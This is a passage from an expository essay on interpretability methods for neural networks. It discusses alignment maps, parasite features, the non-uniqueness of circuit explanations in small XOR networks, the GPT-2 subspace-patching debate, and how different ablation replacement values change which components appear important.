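| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

A perfect score with the 8-layer map therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned the task. How complex the map must be to reach that score is more informative, but nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity is too much. Researchers never settled the same question for probes, which are small models trained to read a concept from activations, even though a powerful enough probe can learn the concept itself.

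Sutter and colleagues also trained the maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with other names. Accuracy was low, although the maps had worked on new sentences with names from the training set. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as a new input.

### What a linearity restriction rules out

If φ has to be linear, the trick with the two bits no longer works. A linear patch adds the same vector whenever the source and base activations differ in the same way. Consider two patches on that network:

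- From (1, 1) into (0, 0). The activations differ by (0, 1), and the algorithm predicts an output of 1, so h1 has to rise from 0 to above 0.5.
- From (1, 0) into (0, 1). The activations again differ by (0, 1), but the algorithm predicts 0, so h1 has to fall from 1 to 0.5 or below.

No single vector can do both, so a linear map can't match this algorithm to this site, whichever directions we choose. Requiring the map to be linear stops us from choosing a separate result for every combination of inputs.

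But the interventions give no reason to require linearity. With the non-linear map, every patch on the two-bit network gives the result the algorithm predicts, so no further interchange intervention could show that the map is illegitimate. Rejecting it requires an assumption about how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three such assumptions: that networks store each concept in its own neurons, that they store concepts in linear subspaces, or that they may use any non-linear encoding. DAS with rotations assumes linear subspaces, so a failed search could mean that the variable is absent or that the network encodes it another way.

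Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that memorize sequences using a clearly non-linear encoding, in which a vector's direction stores which symbol occurred and its order of magnitude stores the position. As of 2025, though, they knew of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly.

In the Pythia experiment, the score with rotations rose roughly as the model's own performance did, which makes rotations seem the more trustworthy measure. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may itself add part of the answer.

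### Does a stricter account of implementation help?

Philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a system implements a computation whenever its states can be mapped to the computation's states, then almost any physical system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Causal abstraction makes that reply precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the 2025 theorem is a stronger version of the old argument, because its maps also meet the causal requirement.

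Under their own condition, "no computation without abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if some lossless translation of the system has that algorithm as a constructive abstraction. The theory in the journal article also requires the allowed interventions to be modular, meaning that a researcher can set one variable without disturbing another. This requirement doesn't exclude the trivial maps, because ordinary interventions on the translated variables are modular under any translation.

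The paper with Harding and Icard also considers three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property:

- It carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform the task.
- It can misrepresent the property.

The paper compares two circuits for hierarchical equality to see how much these conditions exclude. One checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. The other checks only the first pair separately and computes the final answer directly from all four items. Our two-bit network has the same structure as the second circuit, since it stores one input next to a finished answer.

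A translation turns the second circuit into the first. Comparing the first pair's result with the final answer shows whether the second pair matches, so no information is missing. The interventions are less natural, because setting the first pair's result to "different" requires a researcher to fix one variable and also replace the rule for the final answer with one that depends only on the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless find that all three conditions on representation hold. They acknowledge that their account of implementation does not rule out the contrived maps in the theorem.

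They suggest that this may be good news, because on a widely held view a causal explanation should tell us how to manipulate and control a system, and the proof contains a recipe for doing so in terms of meaningful variables. This seems to overstate how useful the recipe is. In the two-bit example, we needed the algorithm's answer to every combination before we could build the map. Anyone who already has those answers can control the output just as well by setting h1 directly.

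Geiger, Harding and Icard add that some of these interventions may be too complex to carry out, and that the maps were hard to find in practice, especially in networks with several layers. The results for the algorithm that copies the first item fit this, but those for the algorithms that compute equalities don't, because the non-linear maps succeeded in all three layers.

Geiger, Harding and Icard's better argument concerns new inputs. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. This kind of explanation is useful because it predicts behavior nobody has observed yet. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task,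 such as comparing prices in Turkish lira. They expect a map to support such predictions only if its variables are "native to how the system works", and suggest that this could justify a focus on linear maps.

The failure on unfamiliar names supports this argument, since a map that had memorized names would also fail on unfamiliar ones. But generalization is a condition here for an explanation to be useful, not for a network to implement an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept their abstraction condition as sufficient for implementation, even when the map is contrived. Anyone who denies that the two-bit network implements the second algorithm still needs a test for which variables are native to the network.

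### Linear maps can also invent a variable

Two papers treat the choice of map as a problem in itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same network and algorithm can have more than one alignment map, and its definition of a representation requires linear maps that never lengthen a vector. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a network and an algorithm agree under interventions from the claim that a particular variable is located in a particular part of the network, which agreement alone doesn't establish.

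Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that requiring linear maps is not enough either. They begin with an absurd hypothesis about English, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("The man next to the counter *is*", but "The woman next to the counter *are*"). No competent language model follows this rule. But a model may have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that changes the verb from singular to plural, and a linear map can connect the two.

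Suppose that the first entry of an activation is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and that the model writes a plural verb if the second entry is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so suppose the activations are (−1, −2) for "man" and (1, −2) for "woman". The absurd rule predicts that patching from "woman" into "man" will produce a plural verb.

- With a rotation, we can patch along the direction halfway between the two entries. The result is (0, −1), and the verb stays singular.
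- With any invertible linear map, we can use the direction (0, 1) with the readout (2, 1). The strengths differ by 4, the result is (−1, 2), and the verb becomes plural.

The readout detects gender and the direction changes number, but nothing in the model itself connects the two. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this pairing a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the model has two such directions and its activations are separated clearly enough, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions.

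In the experiments, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the new coordinates was enough to make gender appear to control the verb on held-out sentences in Pythia-1b. This worked better than a rotation alone.

A more realistic case is two-digit addition, for which *MIB* had proposed that a model might use a variable for whether to carry a one. Patching "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should then change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible maps did. Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions found with these maps to check whether the model used them. Accuracy on addition went from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, close to the average of 99.12 percent after removing two random dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model did not use the dimensions, but not proof, because models can sometimes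 compensate for a missing part. In another test, the same carry signal could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which we would not expect from a genuine carry variable.

The definition of a parasite feature requires the direction that separates the inputs and the direction that changes the output to be causally independent in the model, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues define causal independence only informally. They treat a right angle between the two directions as one sign of independence. This is weak evidence here, because a linear change of coordinates can alter the angle.

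Their plots of the two-dimensional plane give stronger evidence. Moving an addition problem to a point in the plane where problems of the other kind naturally lie did not change the answer. The answer shifted by 10 only at points that no real problem occupied. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, moving a sentence to where plural subjects lie produced a plural verb. This test replaces both coordinates together, so its result does not depend on how we divide the plane into directions.

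## Experiments on networks small enough to check every explanation

The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps covers any translation of a network's activations, however contrived. In practice, researchers often use plainer descriptions, such as "this neuron is high when both inputs are on". They can list every explanation of this kind for a network with only a few neurons and count how many pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this for networks that compute logic functions in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), and found that hardly any had just one explanation that passed.

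### Two ways to search for an explanation

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. An explanation has to state which algorithm the network carries out and where each step takes place. The researchers tested two strategies for finding an explanation.

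"Where-then-what" starts by finding a circuit, which is a subset of the network's neurons and connections. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, which amounts to zero-ablating the rest, and kept the circuits that always gave the right answer. They then read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. A reading passes if the gates' predicted values always match the activations.

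"What-then-where" begins with an algorithm for XOR built from logic gates. It then searches all groups of neurons for those that might hold the algorithm's intermediate values. A mapping from neurons to these values passes only if its interchange-intervention accuracy is 100 percent.

| What passed | Number | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 | Which neurons and connections they include |
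| Gate readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 | How they describe the same neurons |
| Mappings for two candidate algorithms | 159 | The algorithm, the neurons, or both |

Altogether, this one small network had 45,702 explanations that passed.

Only the count of gate readings is purely about redescription. The 85 circuits are different parts of the network. Each can compute XOR on its own, so the claims that each is sufficient are compatible, and the count casts doubt only on a claim to have found *the* XOR circuit. Some of the 159 mappings place the same algorithm in different neurons, and others belong to different algorithms. One of the two algorithms checks that at least one input is on and that not both are. The other checks whether only the first input is on or only the second is. Their intermediate values represent different properties of the inputs, so the two algorithms are competing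 explanations.

### One circuit with 24 readings

A second XOR network of the same size shows how a single neuron can count as two different gates. It had 59 passing circuits with 114,230 readings between them, and Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. Call the circuit's first-layer neurons P and Q and its second-layer neurons R and S. P's activation falls into three ranges:

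| Inputs | P's activation | Threshold at −0.003 | Threshold at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One on | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Both on | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

P means "not both inputs are on" with the lower threshold and "both inputs are off" with the higher one. If both inputs are off and an intervention lowers P to between the two thresholds, P becomes false with the higher threshold but stays true with the lower one, just as "above 2.5" and "above 1" gave different answers in the worked calculation.

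Other readings have the same thresholds and differ only in their gates. In one group of four such readings, R is 1 when the inputs match and S is 1 when they differ. We can read the output neuron as "not R" or as a copy of S. Both readings fit perfectly, because R and S always have opposite values on ordinary inputs. But they conflict as causal claims, because they predict different outputs if a researcher changes R but not S.

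Both readings passed the test for gate readings, so the test evidently did not check such combinations. Patching R alone would rule out at least one of them. The 24 readings use six sets of thresholds, with four choices of gates for each set. Any two of those four choices differ on some combination that ordinary inputs never produce, so a test that tried every combination could leave at most six of the 24 readings. The average of 535.8 readings per circuit in the main example probably overstates the number that would survive interventions on each neuron.

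The search that began with algorithms did use interventions, and it found far fewer matches in this second network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had a perfect match, with 12 mappings in total. The four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair are the same computation with the intermediate values negated. In the first pair, one formula is "at least one input is on, and not both", and the other is "not (both or neither)". The formulas in the second pair compute XOR and then combine it with "at least one input is on", which doesn't change the output.

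### What changes the counts

Méloux and colleagues repeated the count on many networks. Widening each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. These medians exclude networks with no passing explanation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. The researchers had expected this because a network with more to do should have less spare capacity.

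Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of passing circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of readings per circuit, or ways to describe what its neurons did, from 2,270 to 16,400. A researcher who measures only the overlap between circuits would miss the increase in readings.

Preferring simple explanations didn't solve the problem, because sparsity wasn't enough to single one out. The problem also remained in a somewhat larger network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then searched only its small final layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these.

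### A patch that uses an idle route

An explanation can also pass an intervention test and still misdescribe what the network normally does. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, illustrate this with a variant of the three-neuron network from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The activation is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, and the output is

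y = h2 + h3

The output is therefore 1 on A and 0 on B. As in the original network, h1 is disconnected, h2 is dormant, and h3 carries the signal.

Now patch from A into B along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations differ by (2, 0, 1), whose dot product with v is √2, so the patched activation is

(0, 0, 0) + √2 × v = (1, 1, 0)

The output is 1, as on A, although h3 is still 0. The patch has again activated h2 through the difference in h1. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a successful patch causes the change in output, but need not reveal the route that the unmodified network uses.

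The variant has the original's weakness too, since a rotation can swap the roles of the parts. Suppose we describe the activation with the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −2) instead. Then

(2, 0, 1) = 1 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (1, −1, 1) + 0 × (1, −1, −2)

| Part | Strength on A | Strength on B | Change in output per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
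| h3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, −2) | 0 | 0 | −3 |

In the new description, (1, 1, 0) is the only part that both differs between the inputs and affects the output. The direction of h3 now looks suspicious, because (0, 0, 1) is a third of (1, −1, 1) minus a third of (1, −1, −2), a mixture of a direction that doesn't affect the output and one that is normally idle. The arithmetic is the same in both descriptions, so it can't determine which route is the natural one. We need some further reason to prefer h3 and treat the original entries as the parts, such as evidence that the network computes them separately.

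### The dispute over GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who constructed the three-neuron network, think trained transformers do provide such reasons. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, they studied how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification, the two-name task from the Pythia experiments. The model uses information about which name came first. Earlier work had found that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to this task. Makelov and his colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction carrying the name order, both in that MLP's activation and in the residual stream after layer 8.

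They scored each patch by the percentage of the correct name's lead over the wrong name that it removed. A score of 100 percent means the lead is gone, and a higher score means the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What they patched | MLP activation | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

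For the residual stream, "ignored" means not read by the three attention heads most responsible for copying the name. All three patches have similar effects there. In the MLP, patching one direction appears to produce nearly half of the full effect, while patching the whole activation produces none. If the effects roughly add up, the rest of the MLP activation must have an effect of about −55 percent.

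Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could contain two such opposing parts, and that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation, but they consider cancellation unlikely. They argue that a direction of this kind should exist in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and that it would be surprising if all these MLPs took part. They even found one with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is good evidence that finding such a direction reveals little about what the MLP has learned.

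Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" on geometric grounds. Real inputs vary an activation along certain directions, and there is no reason for these to be orthogonal to the directions that don't affect later computation. A good representation can therefore have a large component that has no effect on later computation.

They also find the experimental evidence weak. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for the residual-stream patch, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that measuring the lead can exaggerate an effect when the lead is small, since a fall in the correct name's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 percent removes about half the lead. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share a job, so three patches of this size could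 change the answer even if one could not. Both points are reasonable, but GPT-2's average lead on this task was more than 3 logits, so the small-lead problem doesn't explain the MLP result.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the factual recall experiments is stronger. In those experiments, the search trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction only had to make the model return the other prompt's answer. Many directions might do that without generalizing to other facts.

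Their own results also suggest that whole components can be poor units of explanation. In layer 8, a direction across the combined attention output changed the answer as predicted about 48 percent of the time, but no direction within a single head ever did. Heads 6 and 10, which earlier work had identified as responsible, together reached less than 20 percent. This measure counts only changed answers, so a single head may still contribute something. Researchers who described the layer head by head would miss a variable that appears when they treat the heads as a block.

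The two sides agree on the calculations, and both accept the direction in the residual stream. They disagree about whether an effect that appears only when a researcher patches part of a component shows how the unmodified network works. Makelov and colleagues give weight to the boundaries between components and want further evidence that the network uses that part. Wu and colleagues give those boundaries less weight, and would treat a well-supported case as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure".

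Méloux and colleagues think stating what each side wants from an explanation resolves the debate, since a direction can help predict and control a network even if it misdescribes the route information normally takes. This is enough for people who only want control, but it leaves open whether the MLP normally passes on the name order. The −8 percent result is better evidence on that question, because replacing the whole activation has the same effect however we divide it. A direction inside the MLP might still carry the information, but anyone who claims this also has to explain what cancels it.

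### Testing what the circuit leaves out

Most of these tests examine the proposed explanation and cover little of the rest of the network. The series of posts "Which Circuit is it?" tested both on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several circuits computed XOR perfectly, and *how far can observation take us* reports that noisy and unusual inputs did not distinguish between the two best, circuits 34 and 44. In *poking and editing the circuits*, interventions on individual neurons slightly favored circuit 34.

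*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then treats the whole circuit as one component and patches it, or everything outside it, between a clean and a corrupted run:

| Test | Patch | Result that supports the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit's clean values into the corrupted run | The clean output returns |
| Necessity | The circuit's corrupted values into the clean run | The clean output disappears |
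| Completeness | Clean values from outside the circuit into the corrupted run | The clean output does not return |
| Independence | Corrupted values from outside the circuit into the clean run | The clean output remains |

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one set of neurons, Circuit 34, ranked best on both tests of a circuit's surroundings, completeness and independence.

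The four tests did not identify one set of connections. Circuit 34 has several variants with the same neurons but different connections between them, and all of these had the same scores. This is unsurprising, since the tests replace the values of neurons and the variants share their neurons. Two researchers could therefore agree on which neurons matter but disagree about how one affects another, and their explanations could score the same on all four tests.

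### From small networks to large ones

One fully checked network is enough to show that an explanation can pass the standard tests without being unique, but not how often this happens in large trained models. Méloux and colleagues found that wider networks had more explanations and networks trained on more tasks had fewer. Language models are both much larger and trained on much more varied tasks, so we can't tell from these trends whether they would have more explanations or fewer. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to such models, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should demonstrate this.

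Researchers have begun to run exhaustive tests on selected parts of language models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 Small and in five models that differ from one another only in their random starting point. All six models were at least 98.9 percent accurate on the task with the two names. GPT-2 Small needed three heads, while each of the others needed only two. Among all 144 heads, exactly one pair was enough in each of those five models, so each had a unique smallest circuit.

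*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families, using ordinary questions. Alternative sets of neurons that did the same job were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Whether a circuit is unique may depend on the input as well as the model.

Both studies count sets of heads or neurons, so they measure how often different parts can do the same job. Redescriptions in terms of directions cannot be listed this way, because the coordinates of a hidden variable can be changed in infinitely many ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that changing these coordinates, along with the function that computes the variable, gives another causal model that is just as faithful to the network. Méloux and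 colleagues could count the descriptions of their circuits only because they restricted those descriptions to logic gates.

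## Experiments that change the replacement value

Researchers can also keep a component and its description fixed and change only the replacement value. In Schaffer's terms, each replacement value supplies a different contrast, so two experiments on one component can give different results that are both correct, though sometimes one is wrong.

### Two ways to alter a multiple-choice question

To answer a multiple-choice question, a language model must work out which option is right and then output its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* separates these steps by altering the prompt in two ways. For example, a question about a white object might have the options (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown. A symbol swap exchanges two letters, so the list begins "(B) white, (A) grey". A content swap exchanges two words, so it begins "(A) grey, (B) white". Either way, the right answer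 changes from A to B. The study patches activations from the original prompt into the altered one and measures how much of the original letter's logit returns, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

Both swaps point to the same position late in the prompt. The study trained a linear classifier to read the winning option from the residual stream, then patched only the directions that the classifier used. This had almost no effect at the newline after the last option or at the word "Answer", but the effect rose sharply at the final token, the opening bracket just before the answer.

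The newline after each option is harder to test, because someone has to decide whether "(A) white" corresponds to the option with the same letter in the altered prompt, "(A) grey", or the one with the same word, "(B) white". The study tried both, patching either the whole activation or a single direction that separates correct options from incorrect ones. It does not mention counterpart theory, but Lewis's dishpan example raised the same problem, because one object had a different counterpart under each of two descriptions.

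| What the study patched | Into the option with the same | Llama-3.2-3B, symbol swap | Llama-3.2-3B, content swap | Qwen3-8B, symbol swap | Qwen3-8B, content swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Letter | 0.937 | 0.178 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| Whole activation | Word | 1.02 | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.713 |
| Correctness direction | Letter | 0.870 | 0.747 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
| Correctness direction | Word | −0.01 | −0.281 | 0.047 | −0.003 |

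The type of swap matters most in the first row. In Llama, the newline activation looks almost sufficient for the answer under the symbol swap but unimportant under the content swap. This finding doesn't carry over to Qwen, the study's second model, which shows no such drop.

For the correctness direction, the choice of corresponding option matters far more than the type of swap, and the study infers that the direction is linked to the letter. But "white" is the right answer in both prompts, so the direction should have a similar strength at "white" in each. A same-word patch then replaces a value with nearly the same value, so we would expect scores near zero even if the direction recorded only correctness.

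### The question each replacement asks

Suppose that a component adds 7 to the logit difference on one input, and that its average contribution over many inputs is 5. (The numbers are invented.)

| Replacement | Value | Effect | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −7 | What if the component contributed nothing? |
| Average | 5 | −2 | What if it stopped responding to the input? |
| Random sample | 3 | −4 | What if it responded to some other input? |
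| Matched prompt | 7 | 0 | Does it respond to the one thing that differs between the prompts? |
| Optimized constant | 6 | −1 | What if it had to keep one value, chosen to do the least harm overall? |

All five effects are correct. Mueller and colleagues point out that matched prompts are more precise than constants but miss every component that doesn't respond to the chosen difference between the prompts. Adding random noise is closer to using a constant than to using a matched prompt, because the noise doesn't represent any particular alternative.

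Li and Janson (2024) introduce the optimized constant in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They define it as the value that minimizes the ablated network's expected loss, and they regard it as, in a certain sense, the canonical choice for measuring importance. *MIB* finds it by starting from the component's average and adjusting by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. If the search succeeds, no other constant gives a lower expected loss on that data, so any remaining increase in loss isn't due to a poor choice of constant. The method resembles Lewis's search for the closest alternative, except that it measures closeness by harm to the network's predictions. The definition doesn't require that any input produce the chosen value.

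In 2024, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda's study of best practices found that corrupting a prompt in different ways can change which components appear important. The same year, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders argued in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the network.

Since then, more studies have run two or more replacements on the same components and reported how well the results agree. Benchmarks have instead fixed the replacement. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that assigns each input a fixed altered version, so every entrant patches from the same source. This makes scores comparable, but the scores don't show whether a component would score differently with another source.

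### When zeros and averages agree

In several recent comparisons, replacing activations with zero or with their average gave similar results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ablated sets of components in five language models on six tasks. For sets of attention heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97. For sets of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how the study selected them.

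*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, selected for their importance to math word problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6 percentage points when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 points when they were replaced with averages. The difference between the two drops is smaller than the variation between samples of the data. Ablating five random heads lowered performance by about 6 points.

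*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If the average is close to zero, the two procedures put nearly the same value into the network, so their results can agree.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found this pattern when it ablated units that respond to grammatical agreement. The drops under the two replacements correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations were around 0.0001 or smaller. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ substantially from zero. The high correlations in the first five families are therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the second experiment almost repeated the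 first.

### When they disagree

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, treat the gap between two replacements as informative in itself. In GPT-2 Small, they intervened on the output of each layer's attention block and MLP, 24 components in all, at the last token of 500 factual prompts. They either set the output to zero or swapped in the output from another prompt. Their output measure m was the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one, and they scored each intervention by

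S = E[(m − m′)²] / (2 Var(m))

where m′ is the measure after the intervention. In words: the average squared change, divided by twice the variance of m across undisturbed prompts.

The researchers chose each source prompt from the ten most similar to the prompt being patched, judged by how strongly the network preferred the right answer and how much each layer contributed, rather than using minimal pairs. In one case, they patched an activation from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" into "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", and the correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th.

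For the MLP in the first layer, S was 0.181 with swaps and about 0.078 with zeros. Guo and colleagues conclude that wrong content disrupts factual recall more than no content, and that this MLP transports content. They report a similar result for mean ablation, with scores of 0.170 for swaps and 0.103 for averages.

But swaps tend to produce larger squared changes than averages do, for a reason unrelated to content. Suppose a component adds +1 to m on half of inputs and −1 on the other half. Replacing it with its average, 0, always changes m by 1, so the average squared change is 1. Swapping in its value from a random input changes nothing half the time and changes m by 2 the other half, so the average squared change is 2. Swapping should therefore score about twice as high as replacing with the average for any component with a roughly linear effect, if the sources are chosen at random. The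 observed ratio was 1.65, so the comparison with averages adds little support for the conclusion about content.

Comparing swaps with zeroing is more informative. If the same component adds a further constant k on every input, zeroing it gives an average squared change of 1 + k², while the score for swaps stays the same. Swaps then score higher only if k is between −1 and 1. The same is true in Guo and colleagues' own idealized model. Their comparison therefore tests whether the variation in a component's contribution is larger than its average contribution. This is a real property of the network, though a less dramatic one than "wrong content is worse than none".

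That property depends on the task. On the task with two names, swapping the first MLP's output scored 0.122 *lower* than zeroing it, and usually left the answer unchanged. The largest difference in the other direction was +0.446, for the attention block in layer 9 (counting from 0). Both results use the same measure, so a change of measure can't explain the reversal. The network needs some output from the first MLP in both tasks, but it matters less which prompt that output comes from on the task with two names.

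Guo and colleagues' most striking comparison is less secure. For factual recall, they rank the first MLP first of 24 with swaps but ninth with zeros. Their own values of S contradict the ninth place. No component scored more than 0.007 higher with zeros than with swaps, and the second-highest score with swaps was at most about 0.06. Every other component therefore scored at most roughly 0.067 with zeros, below the first MLP's 0.078. In a later comparison, they report that zeros also rank this MLP first. The ninth place presumably comes from a different way of scoring zero ablation, in which case the output measure changed along with the replacement value.

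### Changing the source prompt

The choice of source prompt can matter even when every replacement is a swap. Guo and colleagues divided each factual prompt into a subject, such as "Yahoo! Tech", and a relation, such as "is owned by". They chose sources that shared the subject, the relation or neither.

When the two prompts shared neither subject nor relation, the first MLP scored 0.214. A shared subject lowered this only to 0.172, while a shared relation lowered it to 0.081. The score for the attention block in layer 9 fell from 0.067 to 0.014 with a shared subject but hardly changed with a shared relation. So the MLP responds mainly to the relation, and the attention block mainly to the subject. A researcher whose prompt pairs all shared a subject would barely notice the attention block.

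General similarity between the prompts mattered much less. When Guo and colleagues drew sources from the most similar prompt, from the 100 most similar, or at random, the first MLP's score stayed between 0.124 and 0.189, with no steady trend. Knowing which facts differ between two prompts is therefore more informative than knowing whether the prompts are "matched".

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found a comparable pattern in GR00T N1.7, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had its largest effects in early layers, especially 3, 5 and 7. In late layers, deleting the whole instruction had the largest effect. Replacing an object's name with the name of something absent from the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym, so an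 experiment that used only that replacement would have found little sensitivity to language. These figures are mostly gradient-based estimates, which in this model correlated at 0.946 with the effects of actual patching.

Some conclusions do survive a change in where the replacement value comes from. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether combinations of an image and a question were safe. They changed one item in the question in 57 pairs, for example from "Should I stop?" to "Should I go?", and changed the image in another 60. In both sets, the verdict was affected by patching the changed part of the input in earlier layers and the final token in later layers. The claim that influence over the verdict moves toward the final token therefore holds for both ways of altering the input.

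### Activations that no input produces

A replacement can also put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, tested three methods for this: adding the average difference between two conditions, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and patching with distributed alignment search (DAS). They compared the resulting activations with natural ones using earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance one set of points must move to match the other. In language models from the Llama family, all three methods produced activations that were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

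Whether patched activations stay within the natural range can depend on the axes used to describe the component. Suppose that natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that if the natural activations form a convex shape, every such patch stays inside only when the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Changing the axes can leave the box tilted relative to them, so that some patches fall outside it.

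Grant and colleagues call a divergence from the natural range harmless if later layers ignore it and the researcher's claim is only about what those layers compute as a whole. They call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not, or if it causes a change in behavior that appears only in other contexts.

Their main example is a small network in which four numbers feed three units:

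u1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network classifies an input as A if the units add up to more than 0. Each class has two natural activations. The patch adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to an activation from class B.

| Activation | u1, u2, u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
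| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two As: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Both patches change the class to A, so a researcher who looked only at the output would count both as successes. For the first B, the whole effect comes from u3, which is inactive on every natural input. Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch succeeds only by activating this hidden pathway. That is true of the first B but not of the second. The second B's patched activation is equally unnatural, but it produces exactly the same unit values as the first natural A.

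Grant and colleagues then extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents context. When that number is between 0.75 and 1, the first patched activation makes the network output C, although no natural input would produce C at those values. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which they say is infeasible.

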